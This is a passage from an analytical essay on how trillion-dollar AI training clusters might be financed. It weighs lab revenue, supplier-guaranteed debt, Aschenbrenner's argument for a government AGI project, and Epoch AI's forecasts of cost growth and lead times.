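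Shareholders have invested much more without anyone's guarantee. Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The share price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. By selling shares worth about a twentieth of its value, Anthropic raised enough to build two of Epoch's one-gigawatt data centres. It already held $131 billion, so it could probably pay in cash for a site as expensive as Microsoft's Fairwater, though that would leave much less for its other commitments.

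Broadcom has also taken on more risk by agreeing to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt as payment for chip rent. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Anthropic receives no cash. It gives Broadcom notes that bear 9% interest, or 13% if it issues them while in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. A dollar of rent deferred for five years at 9% would become a debt of about $1.56. The $42 billion is about a third of Anthropic's $125.2 billion in five-year chip leases, according to 龙 (2026), in *报道：博通同意向Anthropic提供最高420亿美元贷款*, a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, and the notes can convert into Anthropic shares. The arrangement helps Anthropic pay rent before its revenue arrives, but it also means that Broadcom books sales to a customer that pays partly with debt.

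If none of these arrangements overlap, Broadcom could lose about $115 billion on one customer: $29 billion from the first chip deal, $43.5 billion from the second and $42 billion in notes. That is as much as it expects to earn from selling AI chips in its 2027 financial year. The rating agency Moody's counts Broadcom among the strongest large technology companies, but it warned in the Reuters report that Broadcom's risk would grow if the company made several such deals in a short time. Broadcom announced the $63 billion deal less than five months after the first. Campbell and Pau, reporters at The Information, had already called the first deal a bigger gamble for Broadcom than similar ones are for Nvidia, which has more money.

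Nvidia is negotiating a $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI, according to media reports cited in trend.at's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Chip-Anmietung* (2026). That would be more than eight times Broadcom's exposure in the first chip deal. According to 龙's account, Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the investment bank Rothschild & Co, said all this financing looked like a highly concentrated bet on whether two companies can earn enough revenue.

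Sharing a bill among many companies reduces the risk only if they don't all get into trouble at once, and here they might. If customers cut their spending on AI, Anthropic would struggle to pay its rent, and its lenders would try to sell the chips. Another lab would probably want the used TPUs if only Anthropic were in trouble, but they are poor security against a slump in the whole industry, when other labs would want fewer chips too. Broadcom would have to cover the shortfall while its own sales were falling. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on Anthropic's revenue, so Anthropic could lose some of that money as well.

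### From tens of billions to a trillion

The cost argument is about single clusters, but the programme Epoch studied was spread over five sites. The largest site has 0.43 gigawatts of capacity and a $5.7 billion loan. If its chips cost the same per gigawatt as in the first chip deal, the site would cost about $20 billion, a fiftieth of the trillion-dollar cluster in Aschenbrenner's table.

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone have a plan of nearly that size, though it would serve several labs. They describe the first chip deal as the start of a platform to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing through 2028 for customers including Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's deals cost up to $34.5 billion a gigawatt for chips and about $10.6 billion a gigawatt for buildings. At those prices, 20 gigawatts would cost roughly $900 billion. The two chip deals total $97.5 billion, about a seventh of what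 the chips would cost. Epoch expects later deals to become larger and cheaper if the first ones perform well, because lenders will have a record of payments. They have little record so far, since the first racks have only begun to arrive and the lease runs for five years.

Whether a lab could support a trillion-dollar cluster depends mostly on its revenue. If the ratio of yearly cost to price were the same as at Epoch's one-gigawatt site, the cluster would cost about $225 billion a year. A lab that spent half its revenue on the cluster would need to earn about $450 billion a year, more than five times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October. If Anthropic's annualised revenue keeps growing at the same percentage rate as it has since May, it will reach that level in early 2028. If it instead keeps rising by a little under $7 billion a month, it will reach that level in 2031. Aschenbrenner's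 date for the cluster, 2030, falls between the two. A lab could manage with less revenue if it rented part of the cluster to others.

Finding guarantors could be harder. If suppliers guaranteed the same share of the debt as in the October deal, they would have to cover about $690 billion, nearly three times what Nvidia is reportedly discussing. Other investors would have to lend the remaining $310 billion or so without that protection. Blackstone, the largest firm of its kind, manages nearly $1.4 trillion, but that includes property, company shares and other investments that it can't simply move into chips. The hyperscalers could also act as guarantors, but their own building programmes already take up nearly all their operating cash flow. Spreading the deals over several years would help, because Broadcom's exposure to each one shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent. Labs could also sell more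 shares, though Anthropic would have to issue stock worth two-thirds of its November valuation to raise the whole trillion.

Some people in the business think money is already the tighter constraint. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, called capital the primary bottleneck in the AI build-out. The article combines a price of up to $50 billion a gigawatt with McKinsey's projection that data centres could need 156 gigawatts by 2030, and arrives at a total approaching $7 trillion, though multiplying the two figures gives $7.8 trillion. All three companies have direct experience of the problem, because they rent out AI computing and have to raise money to build it. But their difficulties aren't good evidence about Anthropic, which can sell $81 billion of shares and has suppliers willing to guarantee its debts. The $7 trillion is also a total for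 the whole industry, not the price of one cluster.

If suppliers reach the limit of what they can guarantee before revenue has caught up, lenders may charge more interest, or clusters may grow more slowly for a while. A government could also replace Broadcom as guarantor. Banks and insurers would still provide the money, but they would be relying on the state's credit, so the claim that cost will bring in the state would be partly right.

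## Two other views: the state comes for security, or scaling slows

A government that took Broadcom's place as guarantor would be stepping in to provide money. On the security view, officials would take charge of AGI mainly because of what it could do in the hands of a rival state or a company, even if the labs had more cash than they could spend. Others expect growth to slow on its own as clusters get larger and take longer to build. If nobody in government treats the slowdown as an emergency, there would be no takeover.

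### Aschenbrenner's reasons for a government project

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for the security view in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. His case is mainly a prediction that officials won't leave superintelligence to a start-up once they believe it is close, whether or not that is a good thing. He gives four main reasons.

Espionage is the one reason Aschenbrenner treats as sufficient by itself. "In some sense," he wrote, "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project." By security he meant keeping secrets from spies, which is narrower than national security. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, has the model without paying for the training run. Aschenbrenner thought the labs guarded their weights and research so badly that China could take both. Once Chinese intelligence made this its first priority,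 he thought, a private company probably couldn't protect itself alone. Proper protection would mean extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, offices built for classified work, less freedom for staff to leave, and physical security at the data centres.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government assistance. This gives some support to the view that the state will step in for security, but assistance is much less than a government project. American defence firms employ vetted staff on classified sites and remain private companies. A lab could do the same without merging with its competitors or letting officials decide what it trains.

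*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year of studying how to set up such a project, describes all the frontier labs as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party already has access to them. If this is right, a breach alone isn't enough to make the state step in, because spies were inside the labs in 2025 and the companies were still in charge. Aschenbrenner's version depends on the breach being discovered. He thought the discovery was fairly likely to be a major part of what finally moved Congress.

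He also thought that no chief executive should command something with the military power of superintelligence. A company that had it first might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need its employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military. He wrote that the labs' own governance arrangements had collapsed at their first test, probably referring to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

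A government project would do little to solve this problem, since someone in Washington would then hold the same power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of a lasting bad outcome, such as permanent authoritarian rule, as high under a national project and medium if companies continue under light regulation. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. But they partly agree with Aschenbrenner's prediction, because they expect governments to get more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and so see no credible way for light regulation to last. They list seven challenges for a national project, and funding is not among them.

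Aschenbrenner's safety argument depends on how fast AI progresses. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year, leaving the people in charge to make decisions in a "fog of war". In his example, tests give ambiguous signs that the next model might be dangerous, and the project considers delaying its training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A company with competitors would find it hard to wait, and might never see the intelligence. He thought regulation would be too slow for such choices. He wasn't confident that a government would handle them well, but thought leaving them to start-ups was close to "praying for the best".

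His remaining reason is rivalry with China. He expected Washington to pool American and allied scientists and chips, protect the data centres from sabotage, and then use its lead to stop hostile states from building their own superintelligence weapons. This reason looks weaker if China isn't racing to build AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who are working on everything from chips to applications. But Aschenbrenner's prediction depends on what American officials believe about China, and the committee had titled its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

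Aschenbrenner based his timing on two precedents. In 2020, Congress went from near-indifference about Covid to appropriating more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The atomic bomb took longer. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, about $135,000 in today's money, and the full-scale programme did not begin until December 1941. For AI, Aschenbrenner thought the government might be shocked into acting by the discovery of Chinese spies, or by a demonstration that a model could help novices make biological weapons or could hack critical systems by itself. His window for the start of the project, late 2026 to 2028, has only just opened.

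The state built the atomic bomb for security, but money also played a part. Fermi needed public funds because no company had a reason to pay for his work. AI labs, by contrast, have customers and eager investors. If the government starts a Manhattan Project for AI while that lasts, a shortage of money won't be the reason.

The state would not need to buy the labs either. Aschenbrenner expected a joint venture, which he compared to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He noted that this would be an unusually private arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for American nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

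Hastings-Woodhouse describes a more forceful route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept national defence contracts. It also lets the president control the distribution of materials needed for that work. By directing enough chips to one project, an administration could make frontier training impossible everywhere else without taking the labs from their shareholders. Whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

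### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a similar proposal. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security, and the Commission can only advise.

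The Commission named two steps. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and provide the funding. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX Rating", the highest priority in the government's system for directing industrial supplies. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others, so the rating can put a project at the front of the queue for chips without adding to its budget.

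It isn't clear how much money the Commission had in mind. Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, noted that the Commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific investment strategy. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had mostly left this to the executive branch. He proposed it because he thought the United States had to be first and should assume that China might surprise it at any time. He didn't mention a shortage of private money in the interview.

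The Commission was therefore asking for public money, as the cost argument predicts, but for a different reason. If Congress had agreed, someone looking only at the federal budget could have taken the programme as proof that companies had run out of funds. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on its 32 recommendations together, so the result is weak evidence of how many of them cared about this one.

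A year later the Commission's public priorities had changed. The Tribune reports that the Commission's 2025 list began with a new federal body to combine export controls, sanctions enforcement and technology monitoring. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) describes a call for a large initiative to stay ahead in quantum technology and AI. Another recommendation, on the race in AI and other technologies, is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the Commission still recommends the AGI programme.

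### Electricity as a counterexample

Some readers of Aschenbrenner's essay replied that, by his argument, electricity should also have led to a Manhattan Project. Electricity spread quickly, gave a large advantage to the countries that had it, and became essential to making every tank and missile. But private firms did most of the early work, in the open, and armed forces became customers. Governments usually protect only the last few steps of weapons production. For example, anyone can study jet engines, but building a B-2 bomber requires its blueprints and engineers. If an AI model is a general input like electricity, an army could buy access to it and keep secret only the data and tools that turn it into a weapon.

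*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the history behind this comparison. It treats electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads to many different uses, and brings its full benefit only when other technologies change around it. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more once they gave each machine its own motor. Armed forces took many decades to absorb electricity, using it in wireless telegraphs, searchlights, submarines and the aiming of guns.

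In Ding and Dafoe's account, a strong civilian industry mattered more than any one invention. Russia was a pioneer of electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak and its military couldn't take full advantage of the technology. The industry's output per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. If AI follows this pattern, a government that pulled the best labs out of the commercial market could damage the industry its forces depend on.

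In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. That is a reason to be wary of predictions like Aschenbrenner's, but Thierer mainly argues that the government shouldn't take control, and it might do so anyway.

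The electricity analogy fits the AI that companies sell today better than the AI Aschenbrenner had in mind. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, much as they pay for power. But a stolen model works as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it, whereas a country that stole the design of a dynamo still had to build a power grid. Electricity also took decades to change warfare, whereas Aschenbrenner thought a lead of months in superintelligence might be decisive. And if a model could plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself, there would be few final steps left to keep secret.

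Even if officials wanted state control for other reasons, the high cost of training would make it practical. If frontier training needs clusters that cost $100 billion or more, only a handful will exist, few enough for a state to guard or seize. Governments gained similar control over nuclear weapons because uranium enrichment is also hard to do and hard to hide. No government could have kept electricity to itself, because anyone with a river or a supply of coal could generate it.

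Britain and France did nationalise their power industries in the late 1940s, but to reorganise and rebuild them, not to protect military secrets. So the analogy with electricity is good evidence against Aschenbrenner's claim that a national security project is inevitable, but much weaker evidence that the state will stay out of AI altogether.

### Why growth might slow by itself

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) points out that investors don't know what a much larger cluster would earn. The hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus cluster cost nearly $10 billion, so a cluster a thousand times larger would probably cost at least $10 trillion. In one economic model, the best amount to invest in AI today is $25 trillion, a result Epoch calls dubious. Epoch expects investors to fund perhaps a tenfold increase and see what it earns before deciding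 on the next one.

Each increase also takes longer to deliver. Epoch estimated the lead time, from planning a model to releasing it, based on what delays projects of each size.

| What the lab needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
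| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From the top of the table to the bottom, investment grows ten-thousandfold and lead time increases by four to five years, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch applied this rule to OpenAI, which in 2025 probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expected it around 2035. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch's delay is five years because the delays accumulate as the stock of chips grows.

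Slower scaling would undermine the cost argument's first premise, that the price keeps multiplying. A rise from $15 billion to $1 trillion over ten years is only about 50% a year. If the amount companies can pay grows faster than that, they never reach their limit, and the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, a rough guide to that amount, has been growing by about 70% a year. The trillion-dollar cluster would still arrive, but late enough that private investors might be able to afford it.

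Epoch notes that the rule applies to a lab's whole stock of chips, so the largest training run could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if the lab gave it a bigger share. The size of the effect is also uncertain, and Epoch later puts the extra time at eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and says four months is plausible. xAI built the first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though a project of that size would typically take up to two years.

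Epoch also mentions that an "AI Manhattan Project" might shorten lead times by spending heavily in advance, so the lead-time argument doesn't show that the state would stay out. It would stay out only if officials also accepted slower growth. They well might, because in a gradual slowdown no lab suddenly fails to raise money, so nobody has to decide whether to rescue one. But an official who thought China was catching up could see the same slowdown as a reason to act.

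Spending has not slowed since Epoch made this forecast. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put yearly growth in computing spending at threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Anthropic's backers arranged the second chip deal before most of the racks from the first had arrived, rather than waiting to see what the first earned. Lenders could already see how fast revenue was growing on Anthropic's older machines, so they had less reason to wait than Epoch assumed.

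The evidence on single sites is more mixed. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for computing power at one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Of the sites it was tracking, Colossus 2 was due to take the record in July 2026, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips, and hold it for 15 months. Meta's Hyperion would then reach 3.7 million in January 2028. That works out to a doubling about every ten months, a slowdown consistent with the lead-time argument, unless companies have plans for 2027 that Epoch hadn't found. But Epoch had written in 2025 that Hyperion was due in late 2029 or 2030. If both dates refer to the same stage of construction, Meta has brought it forward by about two years.

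### The limit set by chip production

A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's only if the lab uses a larger share of the chip industry's output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they had 20%, and their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, their computing power could grow hardly any faster than the total supply, however much they borrowed.

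More recent figures suggest that this could happen sooner. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year and the two labs kept quadrupling theirs, they would need all of it in 2029. The date is rough, partly because the labs' latest growth figures are for spending, not computing power. Chips improve by about 30% a year for the same money, so computing power should grow faster than spending. But hourly rents for chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, which reduces how much computing power the same money buys.

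More money could pay for more chip factories, up to a point. Epoch calculates that once the labs can no longer take a larger share of chips from other buyers, quadrupling their computing power every year would require the industry's capital expenditure to more than double every year, even with better chips. That expenditure might be $1 trillion in 2027, and three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of what the world now produces. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow dramatically faster. Without that growth, Epoch still doesn't expect progress to stop, since even a flat budget adds chips every year.

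A government would face the same shortage. Public money can't produce a new chip factory in less than four or five years, but officials could take chips away from other uses much sooner. Much of the world's AI computing power is still outside the leading labs, and the Commission's DX rating is one way to redirect new supplies. If chip supply limits the largest clusters, a state's legal powers may help an AGI project more than its budget would.

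### Events that would tell these views apart

Aschenbrenner's view and the cost argument both imply a large federal AI budget, so such a budget would not show which was right. The two views differ on what happens first.

| | Cost argument | Security view | Slower scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens first | Investors refuse to pay for a cluster that a lab wants | Officials discover a theft, a dangerous capability or a rival's advance | Labs wait longer for chips, power and buildings |
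| The state's first step | Money or a guarantee | Vetting, secrecy rules or compulsory contracts | Nothing beyond ordinary help, such as faster permits |
| If the labs have plenty of cash | No project | A project anyway | No project |

A shortage of chips can be hard to tell from a shortage of money from outside, since both slow the growth of the largest clusters, but prices help to distinguish them. When money is short, borrowing costs rise and labs cancel orders, so chips become easier to get. A chip shortage instead raises chip rents while labs still have cash. Rents rose in early 2026 while Anthropic and OpenAI had growing funds and were signing contracts for more capacity, so chips seemed scarcer than money for the leading labs. This may not have been true for smaller companies.

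Public ownership would be ambiguous too, because a government could take stakes in AI companies, or seize them, while investors were still eager to pay for the next cluster. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) discusses such stakes mainly as a question of how to distribute the wealth that AI creates. According to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026), President Trump presented partial government ownership in June 2026 as a "partnership" in the AI revolution. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies because he considers them dangerous, and he firmly opposes rescuing them with public money.

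## How fast the price is rising

Aschenbrenner's table puts the first trillion-dollar training cluster in about 2030. If he is right, companies have about four years to find a way to pay for one, though a slower rise in prices would give their revenue more time to catch up. Estimates of how fast costs are growing range from a little over twofold to fourfold a year, partly because they measure different things.

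### Training runs and computing bills

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most computing power when it came out. It estimates that amortised costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a likely range of 2.0 to 2.9, assuming that a chip loses about 28% of its value every year as better chips appear. Costs based on rental prices grew 2.5-fold a year, as did the cost of buying all the hardware outright. The rate rises to about 3 without the models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices the researchers had to estimate from production costs.

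The most expensive training run in the study was GPT-4's, at $40 million, on hardware that cost $800 million to buy. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI later estimated that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. That is twelve times the cost of GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, so the cost grew almost threefold a year. Epoch got the same total from rental prices as from depreciation and electricity, but this agreement doesn't test the estimate of chip-hours. Both methods use the same figure of 246 million, which Epoch inferred from xAI's often vague public statements.

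The highest publicly known training cost has hardly risen since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that, as of July 2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had still cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4's, after inflation. Labs may have shifted their spending to other kinds of computing, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. They also disclose less, and Epoch AI has little data on the leading labs' training runs after early 2025. So a billion-dollar run may already have happened, but nobody outside the labs has shown this.

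Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from November 2026, gives a faster rate, with training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing power each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives about 3.4, close to Epoch's figure. The older study's rate is probably lower partly because it began with models from 2015 and included game-playing and image systems.

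The labs' total computing bills have grown about as fast as the price of the largest training run, or faster. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's bill has grown about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These bills cover much more than the largest run, so they are a poor measure of its price.

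The bills can't keep growing this fast for long. If Anthropic's bill kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $1 trillion a year around the start of 2029, more than the whole industry now spends on AI data centres and chips. OpenAI may already expect slower growth. It projects $121 billion of computing spending by 2028, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If that figure covers 2028 alone, OpenAI's spending would grow less than 1.6-fold a year from the $50 billion it has committed for 2026.

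### How large the clusters are

Aschenbrenner's table lists the largest cluster of 2024 as having 100,000 H100 chips and costing billions of dollars. xAI's Colossus 1 reached that size in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. It would have cost about $5 billion at Aschenbrenner's price of roughly $50,000 per chip, which includes the building and power equipment. He was right, but he had published the table only three months earlier, so this is weak evidence of his ability to forecast.

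His row for 2026, which lists a million H100s, a gigawatt of power and a cost of tens of billions of dollars, is a better test. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, reached that size in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the site has the computing power of 1.02 million H100s and cost $31.2 billion. Its servers can draw 824 megawatts, and cooling brings the total to about a gigawatt.

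Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, is larger. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its cost at $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts of server power. The site has since grown to 1,246 megawatts and the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the same price per megawatt, it would cost about $47 billion.

It is less clear that either site is a single training cluster. xAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. OpenAI is the only user of Abilene, but according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a whole data centre doesn't necessarily work on one training run. The estimates are also rough. Epoch expects about 80% of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would still leave Abilene fairly close to Aschenbrenner's row.

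Aschenbrenner's price forecast was less accurate. He assumed that computing per dollar would improve 35% a year, which implies that a cluster like Abilene would cost about $15 billion in 2026. Abilene cost twice that. His starting figure of $500 million for GPT-4's cluster may have been too low, since Cottier and colleagues put the hardware alone at $800 million. From a start of $800 million in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, costs grew about 2.4-fold a year up to Abilene, or 2.6-fold up to Colossus 2. From a start of $500 million, they grew about 2.6-fold a year up to Abilene, or 2.9-fold up to Colossus 2.

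*Situational Awareness* also underestimated total spending. It forecast that world investment in AI would reach about $500 billion a year in 2026 and grow more slowly than the largest cluster. The industry's capital expenditure is now approaching twice that amount, while the largest cluster is about the size predicted. Companies have spread the extra money over many sites.

The table lists Epoch's estimates for the largest sites now and some of the largest Epoch expects by 2028. The 2028 figures come from Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, and the current cost of Colossus 2 is the $47 billion worked out above.

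| Site | Date | Computing power (H100 equivalents) | Server power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | November 2026 | 1.0 million | 0.8 gigawatts | $31 billion |
| Colossus 2 | Late 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.2 gigawatts | $47 billion |
| Colossus 2, extended | Early 2027 | 1.8 million | 1.5 gigawatts | $58 billion |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 | 4.1 million | 1.6 gigawatts | $62 billion |
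| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | 4.5 million | 2.3 gigawatts | $86 billion |

Epoch calculates all of these costs with a model instead of taking them from invoices, so they all work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt of server power. In 2025, Epoch expected Microsoft to finish Fairwater by September 2027 for more than $100 billion. Microsoft has since redesigned the site, and Epoch has lowered its estimated price per gigawatt from $44 billion, which probably explains most of the drop in Fairwater's estimated cost.

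Companies have announced larger sites, but their headline prices aren't comparable. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the most expensive* gives a projected cost of more than $200 billion for the whole Hyperion campus. Meta announced $50 billion for five gigawatts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026). That is $10 billion per gigawatt, about what Anthropic's landlords borrowed for buildings without chips, so Meta's figure probably excludes chips. Epoch has found no firm evidence that Meta will build all five gigawatts at this site.

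A planned site in Georgia has a similarly low price per gigawatt (Collins 2026, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data*). Including chips, it would probably cost $90 billion to $100 billion. Another planned campus, on Energy Department land in Kentucky, is priced at $100 billion (Tamborrino 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*).

The largest of these plans is a 10-gigawatt campus, which matches the power in Aschenbrenner's row for 2028. OpenAI leased it from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, in August 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). Filled with chips, it would cost roughly $300 billion. But even a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so OpenAI is unlikely to have the whole campus running in 2028. Fairwater, the largest site Epoch expects that year, would have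 less than half the computing power in Aschenbrenner's row and about a quarter of the electricity.

No other country is building at the American pace. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is no more than Colossus 1 had in September 2024. The Gulf states may catch up sooner than China. The Emirati company G42 owns the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, which OpenAI will use. In June 2026 Epoch expected the site to have the equivalent of 250,000 H100s by December and 2 million by January 2028.

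### When a cluster would cost a trillion dollars

For a target that stays fixed, the earlier formula for how long costs take to reach a limit becomes

years = ln(target ÷ start) ÷ ln(yearly growth).

A one-gigawatt cluster costs about $38 billion, between the costs of Abilene and Colossus 2. If that cost grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, it will reach a trillion dollars, 26 times as much, in ln(26.3) ÷ ln(2.4), or 3.7 years. The table compares this with a training run with an amortised cost of $1 billion, the level Cottier and colleagues projected for the start of 2027.

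| Starting point at the end of 2026 | 2 times a year | 2.4 times a year | 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster costing $38 billion | 4.7 years (2031) | 3.7 years (2030) | 3.0 years (late 2029) |
| Run costing $1 billion | 10.0 years (late 2036) | 7.9 years (2034) | 6.3 years (2033) |

Within this range of growth rates for clusters, estimates of when the cost will reach a trillion dollars differ by less than two years. The definition of "the cost of training" matters more, shifting the date by three to five years even among people who agree on the growth rate. Anyone who counts the industry's yearly capital expenditure could say that the cost has almost reached a trillion dollars already.

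The dates for a trillion-dollar run are of little use for the cost argument, though. A cluster costs about sixteen times as much as a 100-day run that uses all of it, so a trillion-dollar run would need a cluster costing about $16 trillion, roughly half of what the United States produces in a year. Companies would reach their spending limits long before that, and the government probably would too.

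For clusters, 2.4-fold a year is a reasonable summary of past cost growth. Since mid-2024, the most server power at any single site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Epoch's price per gigawatt is nearly the same for every site, so the estimated cost of the largest site has grown at about the same rate. Computing power has grown faster because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

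Construction plans point to slower growth. At 2.4 times a year, a $38 billion cluster would become a $130 billion one by May 2028, but Fairwater will cost about $86 billion. The price of the largest site grows only about 1.5-fold a year from Colossus 2 today to Fairwater, and at that pace it would reach a trillion dollars in 2034. Epoch doesn't know of every site and counts only those where construction has started, so a larger one could still appear, though it would have to be built unusually quickly to be ready by May 2028.

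At today's prices, a trillion dollars would also buy about 26 gigawatts of server power, far more than one very large site has. The 99 data centres that Epoch tracks, most of them in the United States, have 15.7 gigawatts in total and would cost about $600 billion at the same price. On Aschenbrenner's timetable, a single cluster would cost more than all of them combined within about four years.

### What could change the growth rate

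A one-time change in prices hardly moves these dates. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, a permanent doubling in the price of a cluster brings the trillion-dollar date forward by less than ten months. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, so it is an obvious source of price increases. If memory doubled in price and cluster prices rose by the full 63%, the date would come about seven months sooner. The real effect would be smaller, because a cluster also includes buildings and cooling.

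The price of electricity has even less effect, since all the running costs of a one-gigawatt site, including electricity, come to $0.9 billion a year. New power plants cost more, but Aschenbrenner estimated that gas plants for his 100-gigawatt cluster would add only about $100 billion to its trillion-dollar cost. A power shortage is more likely to delay a cluster than to make it unaffordable.

Cheaper chips could matter more, because their effect compounds. If labs bought five times as much computing power every year regardless of price, their training costs would grow fivefold a year if chips didn't improve, 3.4-fold at the recent rate of improvement, and 2.5-fold if a dollar bought twice as much computing each year. But improvement comes in spurts. The amount of computing a dollar bought barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

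As computing gets cheaper, labs use so much more of it that their total spending rises, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If this continues, cheaper chips will make a trillion-dollar cluster more powerful but won't delay it much.

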